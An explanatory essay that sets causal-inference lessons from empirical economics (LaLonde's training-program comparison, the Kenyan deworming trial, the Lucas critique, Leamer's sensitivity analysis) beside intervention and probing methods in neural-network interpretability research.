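# Economics' credibility revolution and cheap causal experiments on neural networks

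## Causal effects in economies and in neural networks

Empirical economists try to measure how one thing in an economy affects another, such as how an extra year of school affects earnings or how a higher minimum wage affects employment. Until the 1980s, most of their answers came from economic theory and from regression, a statistical method that relates one quantity to others in existing data. Several prominent economists doubted those answers. Edward Leamer, for example, complained in 1983 that hardly anyone took anyone else's data analysis seriously. Over the following decades, economists turned to randomized trials, in which researchers assign a treatment by a random draw, and to natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control assign it nearly at random. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) credit the field's improvement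 mainly to better research design, meaning closer attention to where the variation in a supposed cause comes from.

Experiments remain scarce in economics. They take time and money, and some are out of the question, such as a randomized trial of immigration on a whole national economy. Researchers who study neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, can inspect every number inside a network, change any of them and run the program again. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the researcher Chris Olah, calls artificial networks "trivial to manipulate" and adds that, unlike with brains, recordings contain no noise, the neurons are the same the next day, and two laboratories can study the same network. Olah was comparing networks with brains, but the advantages over studying economies are at least as great. Economists gained credibility by finding experiments,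 which raises the question of how far ahead a field is when it can experiment at will.

### Potential outcomes

The answer depends on what an experiment measures, and economists have a precise notation for that. Imbens recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Causality in Econometrics* (2021), that the statistician Donald Rubin made this notation central to the subject in 1974. For one unit, such as a person, and one treatment, such as an extra year of school, Y(1) is what the person would earn with the extra year and Y(0) is what the same person would earn without it. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the causal effect is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0).

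Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that a causal effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the effect of school" is undefined until someone says whether the alternative is a job, an apprenticeship or nothing. Each unit must also have been able to receive either treatment. Holland therefore accepts schooling as a cause of test scores but rejects race and gender. Imbens sees the same difficulty, though researchers have made partial progress by changing how other people perceive someone's race or gender.

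Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend it on the standard one. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for causal reasoning, treats this as a missing data problem, since at least one of the two outcomes is missing for every unit.

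Holland describes two ways around it. The statistical one estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, using some units to learn the average of Y(1) and others to learn the average of Y(0). If effects differ widely between people, even a careful estimate of the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest.

Holland's "scientific solution" is to try both treatments on the same unit, one after the other. This requires that the unit respond the same way whenever the trial takes place and that the earlier trial not affect the later one. Flicking a light switch on and off usually meets both conditions. But students cannot unlearn a year of arithmetic before a second trial, so economists mostly have to estimate average effects instead.

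### Confounding, with ten people

Even an average effect is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten people decide whether to stay in school another year, and someone knows both potential outcomes for each of them, which no real economist could know.

| Group | People | Weekly earnings without the year, Y(0) | Weekly earnings with the year, Y(1) | Number who take the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong students | 5 | $600 | $640 | 4 |
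| Weak students | 5 | $400 | $440 | 1 |

The extra year of school is worth $40 a week to everybody, but an economist who knows only who stayed in school and what each person earned will find a gap of $160, four times the true effect. The five who stayed earn $600 on average (four at $640, one at $440), and the five who left earn $440 on average (one at $600, four at $400).

The surplus of $120 existed before the extra year of school. If nobody had taken that year, the five who stayed would have averaged $560 and the five who left $440. Holland gives the general rule that, when an effect is the same for everyone, the raw gap equals the effect plus the difference in Y(0) between the two groups. Academic ability is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts the comparison.

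If the economist has a record of ability, she can remove the bias by comparing people of similar ability. The gap is $640 − $600 = $40 among strong students and $440 − $400 = $40 among weak students. This method assumes what Imbens calls unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Each ability group must also contain both treated and untreated people. The table was built to meet both conditions. In real data the economist has to assume that no unrecorded factor matters, and a census seldom records motivation or family connections. Assigning treatment by a random draw avoids that assumption because it makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in every respect, recorded or not, although with ten people a single draw could still produce lopsided groups.

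When a correlation is used to estimate a causal effect, even the direction of the error can be hard to guess. According to the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each additional year of education, but a natural experiment put the causal effect at 9%. Most people would expect the causal effect to be smaller than 7%, since able people tend both to study longer and to earn more.

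### Identification and validity

The two figures describe different people, so the two-point gap doesn't by itself show that confounding pushed the raw figure down. The 7% covers all the men in the data, while the 9% applies only to those who left school early because the law let them. Men who were going to university anyway don't affect the 9%. In statistical terms, the two figures have different estimands. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator as the procedure that approximates it from data.

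Identification is the argument, including its assumptions, that the data determine the causal quantity being claimed. Without the record of ability, the data on the ten people do not identify the effect of the extra year. The same earnings would be observed if the year raised everyone's earnings by $160 and those who stayed in school had no head start. More data would not help, because ten million people in the same proportions would produce the same $160 gap with a smaller margin of error. Ruling out one of the explanations requires something from outside the data, such as a random draw or a credible assumption about who stays in school.

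A study has internal validity if it correctly measures the causal effect in its own setting, and external validity if its result holds in other settings. The 9% estimate could be correct for early school leavers in mid-century America and still be a poor guide to the value of a master's degree today.

### The parts of a language model

The networks in most of the research that follows are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model is a very long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the model text, comparing each prediction with what actually came next, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. One complete round of training is called a training run. Its seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the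 starting weights and the order of the data, and its checkpoints are the versions of the model saved along the way. After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same, whatever text a user types.

Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in". Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splitting differs between models. In *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

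The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a large model from 2020). A typical layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. The attention heads work in parallel and carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at "Tower" can draw on the vector at "Eiffel" but not the reverse. The multilayer perceptron consists of simple units called neurons and works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which all layers communicate.

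After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Paris" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

An activation is a number or list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. Activations depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input. A component is a part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer.

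### Both outcomes at once

Researchers often use two interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher can copy an activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the prediction changes from Rome to Paris.

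Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such work, define the effect of a component as some measure of the output when the component has its natural value, minus the same measure when it has a substitute value. Apart from notation, this is the potential-outcomes definition, with a prompt in place of a person. Unlike with a person, researchers can observe both terms in a network because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, the activations and the output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. A language model may pick its next word at random, but the probabilities it picks from are the same each time, and researchers can compare those.

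Holland's light-switch solution therefore works for neural networks, though not for students. The network responds the same way today as it did yesterday, and running it doesn't change its weights. The comparison also avoids confounding, because the same prompt is both the treated and the untreated unit. Economists must also assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which is false if so many people take an extra year of school that wages for educated workers fall. Prompts in separate runs don't affect one another.

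This is a large advantage, but it has limits. The measured effect of an activation still depends on what replaces it, and zero, an average, or another prompt's activation may give different results. The certainty also applies to only one prompt at a time. Claims about how a model behaves cover a whole population of prompts, and a researcher who samples from that population is again estimating averages, with sampling error. Rerunning a trained network also doesn't show what it would have become with different training data. Finding that out takes another training run, which is expensive for a large model.

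Joshi and colleagues go further, holding that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because a researcher who can specify the intervention as a change to particular activations can run it and see what the model does. The objection does apply when the claim is in human terms. To learn what a model would have answered had it treated a request as harmless, a researcher needs to know which change in activations corresponds to treating it as harmless, and the experiment does not show that.

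### Five standards of rigor

Rigor therefore requires more than the ability to intervene. Economists and network researchers both have to isolate the cause, define their variables well, exclude rival explanations, show that the result holds elsewhere, and report honestly. Joshi and colleagues set much the same first four requirements for claims about networks. The demand for honest reporting has a longer history in economics.

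A study has internal validity if it isolates the cause. The $160 gap does not isolate the cause, whereas an intervention on a network does this well if it changes only what the researcher meant to change. Well-defined variables are harder to find in networks. A year of schooling is a rough measure, but people broadly agree on what it is. A neuron's activation can be measured to many decimal places, yet it may not correspond to anything a person could name. Mueller and colleagues note that the features people can interpret often do not match individual neurons.

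Even a perfectly clean experiment can leave several explanations open. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests after a researcher ablates some attention heads, the ablation caused the change on the prompts tested, but those heads may not be the refusal mechanism. They might supply something that many behaviors need. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list what a researcher must assume before patching results can support a claim about a circuit, a set of connected components thought to carry out a particular behavior. One assumption is that the patch has not activated a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Researchers also face the same problem of external validity as economists, since a result may not hold for other prompts or models, just as an economic finding may not hold in other countries or decades.

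Economists came to expect papers to state and defend an "identification strategy". Angrist and Pischke searched a database of economics literature for that phrase and three similar ones, and found 19 uses from 1970 to 1989 and 742 from 1990 to 2009. They admit that using the words does not guarantee a good design. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt the same habit. Their motto is "Validation is not identification", because an explanation may score well on a test that a rival explanation would also pass. Honest reporting matters more when experiments are easy to run, since a researcher who can run thousands of interventions can also choose which few to publish.

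## Evidence from theory and correlation alone

Before the credibility revolution, economists often predicted the effects of a tax cut or faster inflation with a structural model, a set of equations describing how consumers, firms and workers behave. They based the form of each equation on theory; for example, consumption might depend on current and past income. They then used past data to estimate the numbers in the equation, such as the share of an extra dollar that people spend. To evaluate a policy, they put the new tax rates or spending plans into the equations and calculated how the economy would respond.

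### The Lucas critique

These calculations assume that the numbers stay the same when policy changes. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that they generally won't, because they reflect decisions people made while expecting the old policy to continue.

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms see every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession works because firms expect it to end, and so buy now the machines they had planned to buy next year. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of permanence implied, though he expected the ratio to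 be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

Another example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The major models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which firms see the price of their own product immediately but can only guess at prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each firm partly mistakes the rise for extra demand for its own product, and produces more. In simplified form:

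output = normal output + c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here c is a positive number. Suppose that for twenty years people expect 2% inflation. Output will be higher in the years when inflation happens to reach 4%, and an economist who plots output against inflation will find a reliable upward line. If the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, the term in brackets averages zero, and output returns to normal. The line fails to predict the effect of the new policy, even though it fitted the old data well.

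Lucas granted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, which helps to predict the near future but not the effect of an untried policy. He thought economists could still use theory to assess policies that follow a stable, well-understood rule, if they modeled people's expectations properly. Structural models still have defenders, and *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) counts the theoretical definition of causal parameters among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

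### Leamer and the choice of controls

Other studies relied less on theory and more on regressions with control variables. A regression of murder rates on executions, for example, estimates how murder rates differ between places with more and fewer executions, holding fixed the other variables the researcher includes. This is like comparing people with similar ability, but it accounts for many characteristics at once, and it fails in the same way if a confounder is missing. Many studies found that children in smaller classes did worse on tests, even after controlling for demographic variables. Angrist and Pischke suspect this was at least partly because schools often put struggling children in smaller classes.

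In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) compares the applied economist to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and credits the bird droppings. Another farmer uses the same data to credit the shade. As with the $160 gap, more data of the same kind would not settle the dispute. Leamer also described a roomful of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. He argued that adding three more roomfuls would make the average look more precise, but the sensible next step is to get a micrometer.

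Leamer also objected that economists fitted "many, perhaps thousands" of models and reported the one or few they liked, which invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

Leamer's main example was the death penalty. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich had concluded that executions substantially deter murder, and the US Supreme Court cited his work in 1976 when it reinstated capital punishment. As Angrist and Pischke recount, critics found that the result seemed to depend on data from the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose, possibly for unrelated reasons. Leamer reexamined the question using murder rates across US states in 1950. Reasonable people disagree about what else causes murder. Someone who blames poverty will want to control for income, while someone who blames weak policing will want to control for arrests, and the estimated effect of executions depends on which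 controls they choose.

Leamer's remedy was a form of sensitivity analysis called extreme bounds analysis. The researcher divides the variables into essential and doubtful ones, estimates the effect with many combinations of the doubtful ones, and reports the highest and lowest estimates. If the range includes zero, the researcher can't tell even whether the effect is positive or negative. Leamer applied this test to the evidence that executions deter murder and judged that evidence too fragile to rely on.

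McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) criticized this remedy in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* They showed that the bounds contain no information beyond a standard statistical test, and found the method arbitrary in much the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, applied the method to well-known economic models of demand, production and education, and argued that the results exposed flaws in the method, not in the deterrence hypothesis. A narrow range of estimates can also mislead, because regressions that all omit the same confounder may produce similar but wrong estimates.

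### LaLonde's comparison with a randomized trial

Sensitivity analysis can show that estimates disagree, but not which of them is right. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) addressed this by checking whether standard methods could reproduce the result of an existing randomized trial of a training program.

The program, the National Supported Work Demonstration, ran at ten US sites in the mid-1970s. It served women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. A random draw decided which qualified applicants got a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, for example at a gas station or a printing shop. Participants worked in small crews that met often with a counselor. The other applicants got nothing from the program. The program cost about $9,100 for each woman on welfare and $6,800 for each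 of the other participants (all amounts from LaLonde are in 1982 dollars).

LaLonde had earnings before and after the program for 1,185 of the women on welfare and 722 men. In 1975, before training, the two groups of women earned almost the same, $895 and $877. In 1979, women who had been in the program earned $4,670 and the others $3,819, so the estimated effect was $851 a year. The same comparison for men in 1978 gave $886, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about $1,800.

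LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with comparison groups drawn from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The table gives estimates for the broadest group from each survey.

| Method | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in earnings after training | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$3,357 | −$3,363 |
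| The same, controlling for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | −$2,143 | −$2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $425 | $1,714 | $3,097 | $3,578 |
| Controlling for past earnings and all other recorded variables | −$1,228 | −$805 | $2,097 | $1,041 |
| **Randomized trial** | **$886** | **$886** | **$851** | **$851** |

The first row is so far off because the men in the PSID group earned about $19,000 in 1975 and the trainees about $3,000. Controls removed most of that gap but did not reliably give the right answer. With every available control, the program still seemed to lower men's earnings. For women, the estimate using one survey was fairly close, and the estimate using the other was more than double the true figure. LaLonde also tried a more elaborate method that models who joins the program as well as what people earn. Its estimates were generally closer, but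 they still ranged from −$1,333 to $213 for men and from $439 to $1,747 for women.

An economist without the trial could not have picked out the good estimates. One check is to apply the same method to earnings in 1975, before the program, when the true effect was zero. One estimate for women was $870, only $19 from the trial's, but the same method found a gap of about $1,500 in 1975, so a careful economist would have discarded it. Another comparison group was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and had no job when surveyed in 1976. They resembled the trainees in most respects, and their 1975 earnings differed from the trainees' by only $77. With this group, every method gave roughly the same estimate, around $3,000, which was about three and a half times the trial's.

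LaLonde offered such comparisons as an alternative to Leamer's sensitivity analysis. He also reported a tentative decision to use random assignment at some sites of a later federal training program.

### Forty years of reanalysis

Statisticians and economists have repeatedly reanalyzed LaLonde's data to see whether better methods would have succeeded. Imbens and Xu review these attempts and repeat many of them in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024).

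The most optimistic result came from Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba in 1999. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial estimate was $1,794. For each person they calculated a propensity score, the probability of being in the program given the person's recorded characteristics. They then compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores, and came close to the trial estimate. They thought earlier methods had gone wrong by including people who were nothing like the trainees.

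Imbens and Xu find that this success is limited. Several modern methods give estimates near $1,794 with Dehejia and Wahba's men and the CPS, but estimates for the same men with the PSID range from $4 to $2,420. For LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most estimates are negative even after restricting the comparison to similar people. The methods also do badly at identifying who benefits. In the trial data, estimated effects for men with different characteristics range from −$236 to $3,817. With the CPS as the comparison group, they range from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the average is about right.

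Imbens and Xu also repeated LaLonde's check on 1975 earnings, now known as a placebo test, with Dehejia and Wahba's data. Every method that used survey comparisons gave a large negative "effect" on those earnings, even though the program had not yet begun. Without the trial, nobody would have had good reason to trust the main estimates, although this result doesn't prove them wrong, since they also control for 1975 earnings.

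Other data pass the test, such as a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Imbens and Xu found strong support in these data for treating the size of the prize as random after controlling for recorded differences between players. They conclude that nonexperimental methods sometimes work, and that more sophisticated statistics cannot make up for a confounder missing from the data.

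### Probes and saliency maps

Researchers can intervene on neural networks, but much of their evidence is correlational too. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might run a thousand film reviews through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict from those activations alone whether each review is favorable. If the probe is accurate on reviews it was not trained on, the activations contain information about sentiment.

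A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which probes recovered properties that a network had carried along from its input but never used. Lucas's distinction between forecasting and policy applies here too. A probe may predict sentiment accurately from a layer's activations, yet changing those activations might not affect the model's output.

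Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, have a related weakness. They are often made by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel of a photograph changed very slightly. This is causal evidence in one sense, but only about tiny changes to one image. People tend to trust a map because it looks sensible, as when it outlines the dog in a picture the network has labeled "dog". But Méloux and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which the maps could still look plausible after researchers had replaced the network's weights with random numbers. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence of how a trained network recognizes dogs.

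### The dead salmon and the untrained network

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some spots in its brain appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on noise will produce about fifty false positives.

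Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in those averages correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

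The probe's success has a different explanation from the salmon's, and correcting for the number of tests would not remove it. An untrained network still gives each word its own random list of numbers, so the average over a sentence is a scrambled record of its words. A classifier can learn which numbers go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful". The signal is real, but it comes from the words, and only the classifier has learned anything about sentiment.

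Their remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on the trained network, then gives the network new random weights B times, training and scoring a new probe each time. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the trained network and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does. A single match therefore puts p above the 5% threshold, so a study with so few random networks could miss real learning.

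Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 20 random networks and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. Their advantage over probes on the random networks grew in the later layers but was not significant at any layer. They also tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by much smaller margins than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

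The result depends on what the researcher randomizes. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues tested whether a small language model represents where places are in the world. They kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, to measure what the trained layers add to the information already in the word vectors. The trained model's final layers added some information. If the researchers had used a fully random network as the comparison, they would have attributed the information already in the word vectors to the layers.

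### A known answer and a known zero

LaLonde's trial gave him the right answer, within its margin of error, so he could measure the size and direction of each method's error. A random network shows only what a method finds when the network has learned nothing. It can expose false positives, but it cannot show whether a method correctly describes what a trained network does. The nearest equivalent in economics is the placebo test on 1975 earnings, where the true effect is also zero. The comparison using 118 women from the PSID passed that test but was still wrong by about $2,100, so passing does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

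Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. But the test is easy to run on almost any network whose weights researchers can change. Economists can run placebo tests only when they have a suitable outcome, such as earnings from before a program, and they seldom have a trial to check their methods against.

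Network researchers can also get closer to an experimental benchmark like LaLonde's, which came from a program that cost thousands of dollars per participant. To check whether a model uses the sentiment information that a probe has found, a researcher can try to remove that information from the activations and run the model again.

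## Randomized trials in economics and controlled training experiments

LaLonde could judge other methods against a trial because a random draw had decided who entered the training program, so the two groups initially differed only by chance. Economists can estimate how large such chance differences are likely to be.

### Random assignment

Suppose a lottery picks five of the ten people in the earlier example to take the extra year of school. The usual estimate of the effect is the difference in means:

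estimated effect = average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated

This gap equals the true effect, $40, plus any difference in Y(0) that the lottery creates between the groups. The lottery is equally likely to pick any of the 252 possible sets of five people out of ten. Picking the other five instead would reverse the sign of the difference in Y(0) but not change its size, so the differences cancel out over all 252 possible draws.

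| Strong students among the five treated | Number of draws | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$160 |
| 1 | 25 | −$80 |
| 2 | 100 | $0 |
| 3 | 100 | $80 |
| 4 | 25 | $160 |
| 5 | 1 | $240 |

The average over all 252 draws is exactly $40, so the estimate is unbiased. But no single draw gives $40, and about one in ten gives $160, the same wrong answer the economist got when people chose for themselves.

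An economist who runs the lottery once sees only one of these estimates. The standard error measures how far that estimate is likely to be from the truth:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated people, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of their earnings, which measure how much earnings differ within each group. If the lottery picks three strong students and two weak ones, the standard error is about $69. By the usual rule of thumb, the truth lies within two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. An estimate of $80 is compatible with effects from a loss of about $60 to a gain of about $220, so a trial with ten people is nearly useless. With 1,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error would be about $6.

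### The spread of field trials

Leamer described a randomized trial of fertilizer as the ideal research design in 1983 but, as Angrist and Pischke point out, did not urge economists to run trials. Some economists were already running them. Angus Deaton, in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, notes that economists studying American welfare policy used them long before development economists did. Angrist and Pischke trace much of the later enthusiasm for trials to research on job training. Orley Ashenfelter had tried for years to evaluate federal training programs from earnings records, found that the estimates depended on the method, and concluded in 1987 that randomized trials were the best approach.

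Governments then tested large programs this way. Mexico's Progresa offered randomly selected mothers cash if they went to prenatal checkups, had their children's nutrition monitored and kept them in school. Paul Gertler, one of the original investigators, later credited it with the spread of similar programs to thirty countries. In five American cities, the Moving to Opportunity program gave randomly selected poor families housing vouchers usable only in low-poverty areas. The results were evidence against the view that bad neighborhoods are a main reason their residents earn little.

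Trials could also measure the numbers that structural models need. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette temporarily raised the wage of one group of bicycle messengers, then of another. The messengers shifted their working hours into the period when they were paid more, working about 1% more hours for each 1% of extra pay.

In 2019 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer shared the Nobel prize in economics for their experimental approach to reducing global poverty.

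### The Kenyan deworming trial

One of Kremer's trials tested whether treating children for intestinal worms keeps them in school. Heavy infections can cause anemia, abdominal pain and listlessness. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) studied 75 primary schools with over 30,000 pupils in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. A survey in the first schools due for treatment found worms in 92% of pupils and moderate or heavy infections in 37%.

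The Dutch charity that ran the program could not treat every school at once, so it divided them into three groups of 25. Group 1 received free drugs in 1998 and 1999, Group 2 started in 1999 and Group 3 in 2001. The schools still waiting served as the comparison group. School registers were unreliable, so field workers visited each school unannounced about four times a year and recorded which pupils were there.

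In 1998, 78% of the eligible pupils in Group 1 took at least one dose. Many of the others were absent when the nurses came. Miguel and Kremer still counted every pupil under the school where he or she had first enrolled, a method called intention to treat. Comparing only the children who took the drugs with children in other schools would have reintroduced confounding, because children who attend less are also more likely to miss the drugs.

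By early 1999, 27% of pupils surveyed in Group 1 had moderate or heavy infections, against 52% in Group 2, which was still waiting for treatment. In the first year, attendance among eligible pupils was 9.3 percentage points higher in Group 1 than in the other groups. Over both years, a simple comparison of treated and untreated schools showed a gain of 5.1 points. Test scores did not improve, though Miguel and Kremer calculated that the extra attendance was too small to raise them detectably.

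The treated schools got both drugs and lectures on washing hands, wearing shoes and avoiding infected water, so the trial measured their combined effect. Other data can suggest which part mattered. Pupils in treated schools were no cleaner, no more likely to wear shoes, and spent no less time in fresh water, so the drugs probably caused most of the effect.

### Interference between units

Worms spread from child to child through soil and lake water, so treating some children also protects others. This is an example of interference, where one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, and it makes a causal effect harder to define. Without interference, each school has two potential outcomes. But if a school's attendance also depends on which of the other 74 schools get drugs, it could in principle have a different outcome under each of the 2⁷⁵ possible assignments.

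Interference also biases simple comparisons. Earlier trials had randomized children within the same school, and so compared treated children with classmates who were also benefiting. In one trial, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% among pupils who got a placebo. Some of the drop in the placebo group may have been natural, since the researchers had selected children with unusually heavy infections. Other treatments can harm the untreated, which makes a program look better than it is in a simple comparison. For example, graduates of a training program may take jobs that other people would have had.

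Randomizing whole schools deals with spillovers among classmates, because the comparison measures the effect on the school as a whole. To measure spillovers between schools, Miguel and Kremer used the fact that the assignment also determined how many treated pupils attended schools near each school. Among schools with the same number of pupils nearby, those with 1,000 more treated pupils within 3 kilometers had attendance 4.4 points higher. They estimated that spillovers raised attendance in untreated schools by about 2.0 points (standard error 1.3) and that the full gain in treated schools was 7.5 points (standard error 2.7). The simple comparison of treated and untreated schools gave only 5.1 points because attendance had also risen in the untreated schools.

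Evidence of spillovers within schools is weaker, because nobody randomized which pupils in a school took the drugs. Girls aged 13 and over provide some evidence, since the program mostly excluded them over fears that the drugs might cause birth defects. Only about one in ten of these girls in Group 2 took the drugs in 1999, yet their attendance was about 6 percentage points higher than that of older girls in Group 3. This may be because there were fewer worms at school, or because older girls no longer had to stay home with sick younger siblings.

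Spillovers made the program more cost-effective. Miguel and Kremer estimated that treating one child produced 0.14 extra years of schooling in total, including spillovers. The drugs can cost as little as 49 cents per child per year, and Miguel and Kremer put the cost of an additional year of school at $3.50, far less than alternatives such as school subsidies.

### The reanalysis dispute

Miguel and Kremer shared their data with a replication program hosted by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. A team of epidemiologists, including Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey, reanalyzed the trial, first with the original statistical methods and then with their own.

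Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014), in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*, objected to how the first reanalysis had added up the spillovers. The total depends on two estimates, one for treated pupils within 3 kilometers and one for those 3 to 6 kilometers away. The outer estimate was not statistically significant, and they argued that giving it heavy weight added a great deal of noise. In the 2004 article, schools had an average of 454 treated pupils within 3 kilometers in 1998 and 802 in the outer ring, so an error in the outer estimate changes the total nearly twice as much as the same error in the inner one. Leaving out the outer ring makes the total more precise but assumes that spillovers stop at 3 kilometers.

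Hicks, Kremer and Miguel later replied that the first reanalysis had confirmed their main claims. They said it found that treatment reduced worm infections and improved attendance among treated pupils, untreated pupils in the same schools and pupils at schools within 3 kilometers.

In the second reanalysis, *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) questioned the assignment itself, calling the trial "quasi-randomized". The organizers had sorted the schools by area and by involvement in other aid programs, listed them alphabetically, and assigned every third school to the same group, so anyone with the list could have predicted the result. The method probably did little harm, since it's hard to think of a reason why every third school in an alphabetical list would have sicker or more diligent pupils. But the usual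 calculations assume a random draw, and drawing lots would have cost almost nothing.

After several rounds of replies, neither side had changed its view much, and serious questions remained about the strength of the evidence for the spillovers and for the direct effect on attendance. Random assignment had removed any dispute over why some schools received treatment, but the two sides still disagreed about how to analyze the results.

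### The cost of a field trial

An economist who tests a new hypothesis with a randomized trial may wait years for an answer. In Kenya the last group of schools received the drugs in 2001, three years after the first, and the article appeared in 2004. The drugs were cheap, but measuring attendance took nearly 300 school visits a year. The trial LaLonde used was also slow, and it cost far more per participant.

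### Deaton and Cartwright's objection

Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) that people credit trials with too much. Randomization makes groups alike only on average over many draws, but a trial makes only one draw, so its groups may differ in ways that matter. In the Kenya trial, 26% of pupils in Group 1 reported blood in their stool before treatment, compared with 19% in Group 3, and field workers judged Group 1 pupils less clean. Miguel and Kremer thought these differences would, if anything, hide some of the program's benefits.

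In large trials, the standard error is a good answer to the problem of unlucky draws because it already allows for them, but Deaton and Cartwright warn that a few extreme outcomes can distort both the estimate and its standard error. It is better to prevent the imbalances that researchers can foresee. If the lottery for the extra year of school had to include either two or three strong students, the estimate would be $0 or $80 and never $160, and the standard error would fall from about $67 to $40. The organizers in Kenya did something similar when they sorted schools by area before assigning them. Preventing imbalances this way requires knowing in advance which characteristics matter, which supports Deaton and Cartwright's argument that randomization does not remove the need for prior knowledge.

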